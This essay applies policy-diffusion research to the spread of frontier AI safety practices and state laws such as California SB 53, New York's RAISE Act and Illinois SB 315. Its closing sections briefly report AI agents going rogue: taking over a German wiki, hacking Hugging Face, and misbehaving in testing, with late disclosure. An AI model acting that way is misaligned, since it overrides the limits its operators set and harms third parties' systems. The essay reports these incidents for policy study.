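# How AI safety practices spread between developers and governments

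## What spreads, and what counts as spreading

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the governments that oversee them have adopted similar safety practices. Companies publish documents that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for. Governments run institutes that test the same models. They also write laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they require reports of serious incidents. Political scientists have studied for decades how practices spread from one place to another, under the names policy diffusion and policy transfer. Their work provides terms for asking how the AI practices spread and whether they still work in a new setting.

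### Actors and practices

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The relevant governments include national governments, the European Union (EU) and American states such as California, New York and Illinois, which have passed laws on frontier AI. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. Some are public bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and others are independent, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023 and, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), worked with Anthropic on the first one.

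Six practices have spread among them:

- A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, under a safety framework, calls for stronger safeguards.
- A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help to make a biological weapon.
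- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic), above which a model falls under a rule.
- Incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, within a set time, that a model has caused serious harm or escaped its developer's control.
- An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its present name.

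The Illinois General Assembly has put all of these except the institute into one statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. (That figure entered American policy with the Executive Office of the President's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is no longer in force.) The developer of such a model must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework from January 2028, including how it defines and assesses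 its capability thresholds, and hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state had required such audits.

Most of these practices started as promises, and many still are. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists fifteen companies that pledged, in two rounds, to test their products before release. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies then agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, four more joined them later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were beginning to write parts of it into law.

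| Date | Adopter | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing before release |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies | The same commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework |
| October 2023 | United States | Executive Order 14110, with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations |
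| November 2023 | United Kingdom, United States | The first AI safety institutes |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit |
| August 2024 | European Union | AI Act enters into force, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
| July 2025 | European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| September 2025 | California | SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York | RAISE Act |
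| July 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 |
| September 2026 | White House and six companies | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

### Diffusion, transfer and convergence

Convergence means that practices become more alike, whether or not anyone copied anyone else. The Illinois law, for example, closely resembles those of California and New York, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three harmonised enough to amount to a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Convergence is an outcome, and Gilardi insists in *Transnational diffusion* (2012) that it must not be confused with the process that may have led to it.

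Policy diffusion occurs when one government's or organisation's adoption of a practice makes adoption by others more or less likely. The Illinois law is a case of diffusion if California's law in any way made it more likely to pass. If developers had stopped opposing a duty to publish frameworks in Illinois because California already imposed one on them, that would be diffusion even if Illinois had written every clause from scratch.

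Policy transfer is the deliberate use of knowledge about a practice in one place to design a practice in another, and there is strong evidence that it shaped parts of the Illinois law. Dougherty (2026), covering the signing for Capitol News Illinois, reported that the law built on the legislation in California and New York. The wording supports this. METR quotes the sentence of California's SB 53 that requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a framework. The corresponding section of the Illinois law opens with the same sentence, except that the drafters added a starting date at the front and removed "internet" before "website". The clause on capability thresholds is identical in both laws.

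Each of the three can occur without the others. An Illinois legislature that had never heard of SB 53, but had the same worries about the same companies, might still have arrived at a similar law, which would be convergence alone. Transfer does not always make places alike. *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research* (Benson and Jordan, 2011) notes that the EU transferred environmental goals to its member states in a partly coercive way, with only limited convergence at the national level. A legislature can also study a law elsewhere, dislike it and do the opposite.

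The White House accord is harder to classify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accept four layers of control under the accord: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Illinois had made outside audits compulsory twelve weeks earlier, but the accord's drafters could have taken the idea from Illinois, from ordinary corporate auditing, or from researchers who had been urging AI developers to adopt internal audit for some time. Until someone shows which source they used, the shared audit requirement counts only as convergence.

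Wolman's *Policy Transfer* (2009) uses "diffusion" for any spread of a policy, even when governments respond separately to similar problems. It uses "transfer" for the cases of diffusion in which the adopter knew about the policy elsewhere. Gilardi's narrower definition of diffusion, which requires earlier choices to influence later ones, suits the AI case better because one of the disputed questions is whether the adopters influenced one another at all.

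### Who, what, from where, to what degree

Establishing that a transfer happened is only a start. In 1996, the British political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh gave the field its standard set of questions, which they returned to in *Learning from abroad* (2000). They ask who transfers a practice and why, what they transfer, from where, to what degree, and what helps or hinders the transfer.

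Their original answer to "who" listed elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, experts and "policy entrepreneurs", and supranational institutions. Benson and Jordan describe how later researchers added think tanks, consultants, philanthropies and transnational corporations. The longer list is needed for AI. METR, an expert body, and Anthropic, a company, did much of the early work of spreading safety practices, and Anthropic wrote the first framework, which gave others something to work from.

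What spreads can be concrete, such as a statute's reporting deadline or a testing institute. An idea can also spread with no text attached, as the "if-then" commitment did. Under such a commitment, a developer applies a given safeguard if its model shows a given ability. Dolowitz and Marsh also count negative lessons, where the importer learns what to avoid.

Governments look for practices first in their own past, then in other governments, preferably ones with a reputation for innovation in the field. Later studies found that practices also spread up and down between levels of authority, such as from cities to states, which is called vertical diffusion. In AI, the most important vertical route is from companies into law, since California and Illinois now require frameworks that developers first wrote for themselves.

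Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer:

- Copying is direct and complete transfer, as with the threshold clause that Illinois shares with California.
- Emulation, in their sense, takes over the ideas behind a practice and leaves the details. Most company frameworks look like this. METR found many elements in common among the twelve but also judged each policy unique.
- Combination mixes elements from several places. California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, New York gives them 72 hours, and Illinois has California's framework clause with New York's 72 hours.
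- Inspiration means that a practice elsewhere prompts a change whose final form does not draw on the original. A state that watched California act on frontier models and then wrote a law about chatbots for children would be an instance.

A single law can show more than one degree, as the Illinois act does, so it makes more sense to grade clauses than whole statutes. Four degrees are enough to describe the AI cases, though the political scientist Richard Rose later proposed seven, starting from "photocopying". Benson and Jordan worry that with so many categories almost any movement of knowledge could pass for policy transfer.

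The word "emulation" has two meanings in this research. In Dolowitz and Marsh, it describes how much of a practice the adopter took, namely the idea but not the details. In diffusion research, it describes why the adopter wanted the practice, which is that others had it. A government emulates only in the second sense if it copies a foreign law word for word purely because admired countries have it, and only in the first if it takes just the idea of the law after carefully studying its results. From here on, "emulation" on its own means the motive.

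### Why the mechanism matters

Diffusion researchers have proposed a great many mechanisms, and Gilardi sorts them into four.

- Learning is adopting a practice because of evidence about what it did elsewhere.
- Emulation is adopting a practice because of who else has it, whatever its results.
- Competition is adopting or avoiding a practice because of what rivals' choices would cost or gain the adopter.
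- Coercion is adopting a practice because a more powerful body requires it or attaches penalties or rewards to it.

Gilardi would rather not count coercion as spreading, since an order from above differs from influence among equals, but he includes it because much of the literature does. It makes sense to include it here too, because the EU and several American states now legislate for AI companies.

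The mechanism by which a practice spreads helps predict whether it will work where it arrives. An adopter that learned has looked at results, so it has some idea of which part of the practice produced them. An adopter that emulated needs to copy only what others can see, which may be little more than a name. Wolman cites Karen Mossberger's research on enterprise zones, American schemes for reviving poor districts, whose label spread more than their content and was applied to a very wide range of programmes. Competition favours whatever rivals and customers notice. Gilardi reports a study in which countries tended to strengthen labour rights if they traded heavily with partners that protected workers well, but the effect was stronger on their laws than on their practice. An adopter under coercion has reason to supply what the enforcer checks, and Benson and Jordan warn that demand created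 by coercion may not last, because entrenched interests can secretly undermine the policy or openly resist it.

For example, much of the value of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless. A developer that starts testing because its rivals publish results has a reason to publish its own, but it may have less reason to fund elicitation than a developer that has seen careful elicitation reveal abilities a quick test missed. Their reports could still look much the same. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve company frameworks, though it is not clear from the count why the other five lack one.

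How a practice spreads tends to affect how well it works, but there are exceptions in both directions. A coerced practice can work well if the enforcer checks the right thing. Those who adopt a practice by learning from others can misread the evidence, and Dolowitz and Marsh describe transfers that fail because the borrower knew too little about the policy, copied too little of it, or ignored differences in setting. The larger difficulty is that motives are hard to observe. Governments may pass the same foreign-inspired law under pressure from a stronger power, by copying it without much thought, or after studying how it worked elsewhere. Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, concedes that these are often hard to tell apart.

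## How to tell copying from coincidence

Before asking why a government copied a practice, researchers have to show that it copied at all, because similar practices can arise in other ways. Two governments may face the same problem or react to the same event, and separately reach the same answer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, for instance, legislators in many countries began to worry about the same few companies at about the same time. Two governments may also share an author, such as an advocacy group that offers both the same draft. In either case their laws will look alike even if neither government paid attention to the other.

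Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, repeats a warning from earlier work that researchers with coarse expectations easily mistake independent decisions for diffusion. He adds that the local conditions behind a policy often cluster geographically, so neighbours may adopt it together because their conditions are similar.

Governments can adopt similar AI policies without copying each other. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national AI strategies and found that 71 promised support for national AI research and 68 promised ethical use of AI. A government would probably have included both goals without reading another country's strategy, so the agreement is weak evidence of copying. Faveri and Bhasin caution that analysts who ignore timing may mistake coincidence for the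 effect of communication or coercion.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. Das and Guha recorded which of 23 fields each register contained, such as a system's legal basis or its risks. If governments had copied recent registers, those that appeared close together in time should be the most similar. Across 120 pairs, similarity averaged 0.540 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for registers that appeared within two years of each other and 0.504 for the rest. When Das and Guha shuffled the dates at random, a gap at least that large turned up about 18% of the time, so they found no significant convergence. The test would miss some kinds of copying, however, because a government that borrowed from a five-year-old register would count against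 the hypothesis.

### Event history analysis

The usual statistical method for separating these explanations is event history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought into research on American states in 1990. The researcher builds a dataset with one row per year for each government that could adopt a policy. The outcome is 0 in each year the government does not adopt the policy and 1 in the year it does. The researcher then drops that government from later years, since it can no longer adopt the policy for the first time.

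From these rows the researcher estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a government adopts this year given that it has not adopted so far:

h(i, t) = P(government i adopts in year t | i has not adopted before year t)

A common version, the logit model, relates the hazard to its possible causes:

log[h / (1 − h)] = a(t) + b × (others' adoptions) + c × (local traits)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adopting. The term a(t) varies by year but is the same for every government, so it absorbs shocks that reach all of them at once, such as an alarming scientific report. Local traits, such as income or the governing party, allow for similar places making similar choices on their own. If b still differs from zero with both in the model, others' adoptions predict a government's choice in a way that neither the year nor the measured traits explain, which is the statistical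 sign of diffusion.

The sign of b does not prove copying, because a shock that reaches only some governments, an unmeasured trait, or a shared author can also push b away from zero. The researcher can include a term for shared authors only if they know who drafted what.

### Antismoking laws in 675 cities

Many studies put a single variable for neighbours' adoptions into this equation. It can suggest that a policy diffused but not why, since learning, emulation and competition can all make a city more likely to follow its neighbours. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate these mechanisms by giving each its own variable. They followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, and made it harder for young people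 to get cigarettes.

| Mechanism | Variable | Change in a city's odds of adopting, with each mechanism tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities that already have the law | 49% higher for every ten percentage points |
| Competition | "Outflow": population of nearby cities without the law, divided by the city's own population | 33% lower for a one-standard-deviation rise |
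| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has a similar law, and whether state law bars cities from acting | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with a bar |

The learning variable rests on the idea that a city can learn only from laws that others have tried, and can learn more when those laws affect more people. Outflow measures the fear that smokers will eat in the next town. If a small town is beside a city with five times its population, and neither restricts smoking in restaurants, outflow is 5.0 for the town and 0.2 for the city, because the town has far more business to lose, relative to its size, if it acts alone. Outflow is zero if every city within ten miles already has the law, or if there are no cities within ten miles.

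Shipan and Volden, who call emulation "imitation," reasoned that smaller cities want to look like bigger ones, so their variable for Oakland, for example, depends on whether San Francisco has acted. States mostly coerced their cities into doing nothing, which is the opposite of the kind of coercion that matters most for AI. The tobacco industry lobbied for state bans on local laws because it was losing to stricter local laws.

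An effect on odds can sound larger than it is. In a typical year, about 1.5% of the cities that did not yet have a given law adopted it. Tripling the odds would raise that to about 4.4%.

The mechanisms overlap, since a city's nearest larger neighbour is also one of the cities it can learn from. Shipan and Volden therefore put all four into one model, along with the city's wealth, education and form of government, the state's smoking rate and tobacco production, and a separate term for each year. All four effects remained, but the emulation effect shrank most. Having a larger neighbour with the law had tripled a city's odds of adopting it, but now raised them by about 58%, mainly because much of what had looked like emulation was learning. The learning effect fell by about a fifth and the competition effect by a quarter, while the coercion effect barely changed.

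Shipan and Volden used timing to check whether their variables measured what they intended. A city that wants to look like its neighbour has no reason to wait for results, so emulation should happen quickly or not at all. The effects of learning and competition should last longer, because evidence about a policy stays useful for years and an economic threat lasts as long as the neighbour's policy does. When they replaced each variable with its value two years earlier, the coefficient for emulation fell by nearly half and was barely significant, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

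City size mattered too:

- Each additional percentage point of the state's population under a law raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute the difference to larger and more capable governments.
- A neighbour of equal size without the law lowered the odds by about 4.2% in a city of 50,000. The effect disappeared at about 147,000 people.
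- A larger neighbour with the law raised the odds by 59% in a city of 50,000 and by 34% in one of 500,000. That effect reached zero at about 1.2 million people.
- Coercion by the state was about equally effective whatever the size of the city.

The learning variable is the weak point because it doesn't measure whether the laws worked. It is close to a count of earlier adopters, and Gilardi's tally of more than a hundred diffusion articles shows that researchers had used such counts seven times to measure emulation and four times to measure learning. He argues that a good measure of learning has to include outcomes. Shipan and Volden defend the variable by arguing that cities rarely repealed these laws and health research found them effective, so wide adoption was a fair stand-in for success. The effect also persisted, which supports them because an effect of fashion alone should have faded.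 The same shortcut would be harder to defend for company safety frameworks, the first of which dates only from 2023.

### Party control and 602 state policies

The factors that predict adoption can also change over time. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) assembled 602 policies that American states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from education to guns. They fitted a hazard model for each decade to find out whether similarity in geography, in demography and economy, in voting, or in party control of the state government best predicts that one state will follow another.

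To compare the kinds of similarity on one scale, they scored each state that had not yet adopted a policy on each kind. The score runs from −1 to +1 and compares the number of adopters among the states most like the state being scored with the number expected by chance. If 16 states have adopted a policy and 5 of them are among the 15 nearest to Ohio, Ohio's geographic score is 0.01, because random adoption would produce about the same number. If 10 of the 16 were among the 15 nearest, the score would be 0.998.

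Until 2000, geographic proximity was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy. In the 1970s its coefficient was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for similarity in the presidential vote, and party control had no consistent effect. By the 2010s the coefficient for proximity had hardly changed, at 0.42, but the coefficient for the presidential vote had risen to 0.48 and the one for party control to 0.64, so a move from 0 to 1 on the party score went with nearly double the odds of adoption. The party control effect held only for states in which one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Adoption by other divided governments did not help predict whether a divided government would adopt a policy.

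DellaVigna and Kim then tested whether voters' opinions could explain the result. When they added survey data on policy views and figures on migration between states, the coefficients for geography and demography fell by nearly half, and the coefficient for voting fell by almost a third. The coefficient for party control hardly changed. They also looked at states that switched from divided to single-party government. In the last two decades, but not earlier, these states became more likely to pass laws associated with the party that had taken control, and no more likely to pass bipartisan ones.

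The study of switches is the paper's best evidence that party control causes states to adopt certain laws, but it does not show that one state's law causes another's. Because a party's legislators share donors, advisers and a national programme, they might pass similar laws everywhere even if no state went first. DellaVigna and Kim do not present their diffusion estimates as causal, and they note that a common shock, such as a shared lobbyist, could produce the same pattern as learning.

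### The fall from 100 to 50

There are too few frontier AI laws to run a model like this on them yet. Shipan and Volden had more than 34,000 observations and roughly 500 adoptions, whereas three states have enacted comprehensive frontier AI laws, and almost any explanation will fit three events. The alternative is to look for inherited details. Scholars work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes may write the same correct sentence without contact but are unlikely to make the same odd error. The equivalent in a statute is a detail that the problem does not require, that other drafters settled differently, and whose first appearance can be dated.

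The definition of "catastrophic risk" contains an arbitrary detail, the number of casualties. Each of the state laws is aimed at very large-scale harm and needs a figure for how large, but nothing about biological weapons or cyberattacks makes 50 casualties a better figure than 40 or 200. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, gives the figure as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September gives it as 50. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so the cut came in one of those. The September analysis lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but the list does not include the new figure, which widened the bill by bringing smaller disasters within the definition.

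*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), follows the number from California into New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the Illinois law and a Massachusetts bill. CSIS describes the figure as a number of deaths, but the California statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts serious injuries.

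| Text | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, earlier version | 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
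| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Massachusetts S. 2630, pending in mid-2026 | 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Michigan H.B. 4668, pending in mid-2026 | 100 | More than $1 billion |

The damage figure is weaker evidence of copying, because a billion dollars is a round number and several bills already had it before California changed anything. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is no better, since it was in general use before any of these laws.

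How much should the number 50 change anyone's mind? Illinois is a good place to work this out, because Dougherty's reporting and the clauses that the law shares with California's have already supplied the answer. Suppose that one did not know this, and had only two hypotheses: the drafters took the definition from an earlier state law, or they wrote their own with the same dangers in mind. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the number favours the first over the second:

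LR = P(the figure is 50 | copied) / P(the figure is 50 | written separately)

Drafters who copy a definition usually keep its numbers, so the probability that Illinois would use 50 if it copied is perhaps 0.9. Drafters working alone might have picked 10, 50, 100 or 1,000, or no number at all, as in SB 1047, so the probability that Illinois would use 50 without copying is perhaps 0.15. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so someone who started with even odds should now think it 86% likely that Illinois copied. Both inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If separate drafters would choose 50 in 45% of cases, the ratio would be 2 and the probability of copying 67%.

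The words around the number are much stronger evidence. California's July draft covered crimes that a model commits with "limited human intervention". By September the phrase was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the list of crimes had become murder, assault, extortion and theft. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the same phrase, crimes and exclusions for the Illinois law. It also gives "damage to, or loss of, property", which is California's September wording, where the July draft had "damage to rights in money or property". If separate drafters would choose the phrase about oversight one time in a thousand, which seems generous to coincidence, that phrase alone has a likelihood ratio of 900. The match with the September wording also shows that whoever wrote the Illinois definition worked from California's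 later text or from something closely related to it.

One should not simply multiply the ratios for every shared detail, because the details may not be independent. Drafters in this field read the same reports and company policies, so two who had never seen each other's work might still share several phrases.

New York is more informative than Illinois because its text changed. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California settled on a threshold of 50 casualties. In October 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* still described the New York bill as having a narrower standard, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. The final version moved to 50 casualties and to a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine calls virtually identical to the Illinois one. According to CSIS, it also added loss of control to the risks it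 covers, adopted California's revenue test of $500 million, and dropped its special provision for models distilled from larger ones.

A bill that changes on several points to match another state's new law is better evidence of copying than two bills that always agreed. If New York's legislators had preferred 50 from the start, they would not have passed 100. A common shock could account for the changes only if it moved them towards California on all these points in a short time. Michigan's bill kept 100, which suggests that nothing in the subject itself led everyone towards 50, though a bill at such an early stage has also had fewer chances to change.

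### When the drafter is the same

The trace is much less useful for telling whether Illinois copied California or one group supplied the definition to legislators in both states. In either case, the probability that the Illinois law would contain the number 50 and the same wording about oversight is about 0.9. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore about 1, and finding more matching phrases won't help distinguish them.

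State AI laws may resemble each other because the same groups worked on them. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and CSIS reports that lawmakers in different states coordinated and that many of the same organisations worked on several of the laws. Similar text has also appeared when there was no law to copy. An earlier version of the RAISE Act used a test much like the one in SB 1047, covering models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so the resemblance cannot be explained by California having adopted the test.

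The distinction matters because diffusion requires that one adoption make another more likely. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, advocates might still have taken the same draft to Illinois, and legislators there might have been just as willing to pass it. In that case, California's law had no influence, however closely the texts match. But if Illinois legislators were reassured that the home state of most big American developers had already imposed these duties, California's influence may have been large, even though the statutes would be the same.

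Other evidence could separate the two. Dated drafts and emails would show who first wrote "50" and who sent it to whom. Interviews with legislators might show whether California's decision changed any votes, though politicians have reasons to give flattering accounts of how they decide. If some states that the advocates never lobbied began to adopt the definition after California did, a shared drafter would be a poor explanation.

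### Does party control fit?

DellaVigna and Kim's results suggest that recent policies spread mainly between states governed by the same party. If so, frontier AI laws should follow party lines more closely than regional ones, and so far they have. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when each state acted, and no two of the three share a border. LegiScan lists two sponsors for California's bill, both Democrats.

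Size, rather than party, could explain why California, New York and Illinois adopted these laws, since all three are among the six most populous states. The other three are Texas and Florida, which Republicans govern, and Pennsylvania, where the parties share power. None of them had enacted a comparable law by July 2026, when Illinois became the third state to do so. If all six had been equally likely to adopt and three of them did, the chance that the three would be exactly the Democratic ones is 1 in 20. That suggests size alone doesn't explain the pattern, but anyone choosing a cutoff of six states already knows which ones adopted.

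Votes within the legislatures were less partisan than the pattern of adoption across states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 and the final version by 29 to 8. DellaVigna and Kim measure which party runs the state, not how the minority votes, so these votes don't contradict their work. But the votes make it less likely that the laws' content keeps Republican states from adopting them.

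Federal politics may explain why adoption has followed party lines. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier models, and in December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Republican governor who signed a frontier AI law would be defying a president of the same party, whereas Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, used his signing to criticise Congress and the president for not passing a federal one. These incentives would produce the party split even if no state had looked at another's law. A frontier AI law in a Republican state would be evidence against this explanation, and one in Michigan, where the parties share power, would be weaker evidence against it.

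## Learning: adopting what has been seen to work

The shared wording in the frontier AI laws shows that drafters copied. Whether they also learned depends on what they knew about the original, especially whether they had evidence of its effects.

### What counts as learning

To show that a policymaker learned, a researcher has to establish that the policymaker saw evidence of what the practice did elsewhere, changed a belief because of it, and acted differently because of the new belief. A legislator who reads a favourable evaluation after deciding how to vote has not learned in this sense, and neither has one who counts the states that have a programme without asking how well it is working.

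The evidence can concern two different kinds of effect. One is what the policy achieves, such as fewer uninsured children or fewer accidents. The other is what happens to the politicians who propose it: whether the bill passes, whether the governor signs it, and whether voters punish anyone. A simple way to write the decision is

adopt if a × E(public benefit | evidence) + b × E(political gain | evidence) > cost

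where E( ) is the value the policymaker expects, given the evidence, and a and b are the weights that he or she puts on each. Policy learning changes the first expectation and political learning changes the second. A veto, for example, is strong evidence about political gain and almost none about public benefit, because a vetoed law never takes effect.

A well-known demonstration of policy learning comes from American health insurance. In 1997 Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program, which paid states to cover children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, but could not afford private cover. States had considerable freedom in designing their programmes, and *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) studied the changes they made between 1998 and 2001. Each row of the data paired one state with another in a given year and recorded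 whether the first had changed its programme to look more like the second's. Pairing states this way lets researchers study which states others copy, which is hard to do with the usual design of one row per state.

Volden found that states were more likely to move towards programmes that had raised insurance rates among poor children. They also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets, which makes sense if a programme that works in a similar place is more likely to work at home. One possible objection is that if many states were becoming more generous on their own, each would seem to be copying whichever states were already generous. But the analysis is still much closer to a test of learning than a count of earlier adopters would be, because it includes a measure of success.

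*Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) examines cuts to unemployment benefits in rich democracies, where governments could see how cuts abroad had affected unemployment and how the governments that made them did in elections. Right-wing governments responded more to the electoral consequences, and left-wing governments more to the effects on unemployment. One explanation is that each side looked for the information that could change its mind, because a party that already believes cuts work mostly wants to know whether making them will lose it votes.

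### Three conditions for policy learning

Shipan and Volden argue in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021) that learning of the first kind is likely only when there are experiments others can observe, enough time to learn from them, and policymakers with the incentives and expertise to use what they see.

Two American responses to COVID-19 illustrate the difference time makes. Governors issued stay-at-home orders in March 2020 on a theory that most experts supported but that had little evidence. In a little more than two weeks, the number of states with an order went from one to thirty-eight. Mask mandates took months to spread. A few states tried them in April, and evidence built up from laboratory work, other countries and then the states themselves. One study estimated that mandates in fifteen states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases by mid-May. Senior Republicans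 began to endorse masks around the same time, which made it politically easier for Republican governors to require them. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had earlier blocked local governments from requiring masks, but partly reversed himself. By August, most states had a mandate.

Few policies have ever had a full cost-benefit analysis, so Shipan and Volden also count a policy as good if it achieves its own goals or follows best practice. The best-practice test is risky for AI. A safety practice can come to be called best practice simply because many companies have adopted it, and its spread would then serve as the evidence for its quality.

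### The argument that nobody can have learned yet

Applied to frontier AI, the conditions give an argument that learning cannot be the main reason safety practices have spread:

1. Policymakers can learn what a practice achieves only if its results are visible, arrive in time, and reach people who want to use them and know how.
2. Safety frameworks and capability thresholds exist mainly to prevent severe harms, which are rare, so a few years without one reveal little.
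3. Developers hold most of the other results.
4. Developers replace their models faster than researchers can finish studying them.
5. So policymakers cannot yet know what these practices achieve, and the practices must have spread for other reasons.

A few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that safety frameworks work. If twelve developers each followed a framework for two years, and each had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none occurred. A clean record over those 24 developer-years therefore can't rule out a risk that almost anyone would find intolerable. Showing that frameworks reduce the risk is harder still. If they cut the yearly chance from 2% to 1%, a researcher would need roughly 2,300 developer-years with frameworks, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance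 level. Twelve developers would take nearly two centuries to accumulate the years with frameworks, and the group without them shrinks as the practice spreads.

The third premise also has good support. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Companies can also keep quiet about failures. In September 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier that year and that the company had not disclosed it. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before.

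*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family that misbehaved during testing on 26 June. OpenAI discovered the misbehavior in September. By the time Forlini wrote about it in mid-October, the company's flagship was the next model, GPT-6 Astra. An outside researcher who began a careful study of the June model in October would be studying a model that was no longer at the frontier.

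The argument does not establish its last step. Its premises show that nobody can have learned much about whether a whole safety framework prevents catastrophes. But people could still have learned about parts of a framework, such as how a developer isolates a model during tests or monitors what the model does, because those parts fail often enough to study.

### Incidents as evidence

The usual reply to the argument is that people can study less severe events in place of the rare outcome. Airlines use near misses to find out whether a procedure is safe, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If a safeguard cuts a developer's serious incidents from two a year to one, the same statistical test needs only about 24 developer-years with the safeguard and 24 without. In evaluations, a developer can also run attacks against a model with and without a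 safeguard and count how many succeed.

OpenAI has published the largest set of such cases from a single developer's own systems that outsiders can now read. It set up a page for them after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first six reports under a new disclosure framework on 17 September. By 16 October there were 19 reports. Most of the events happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

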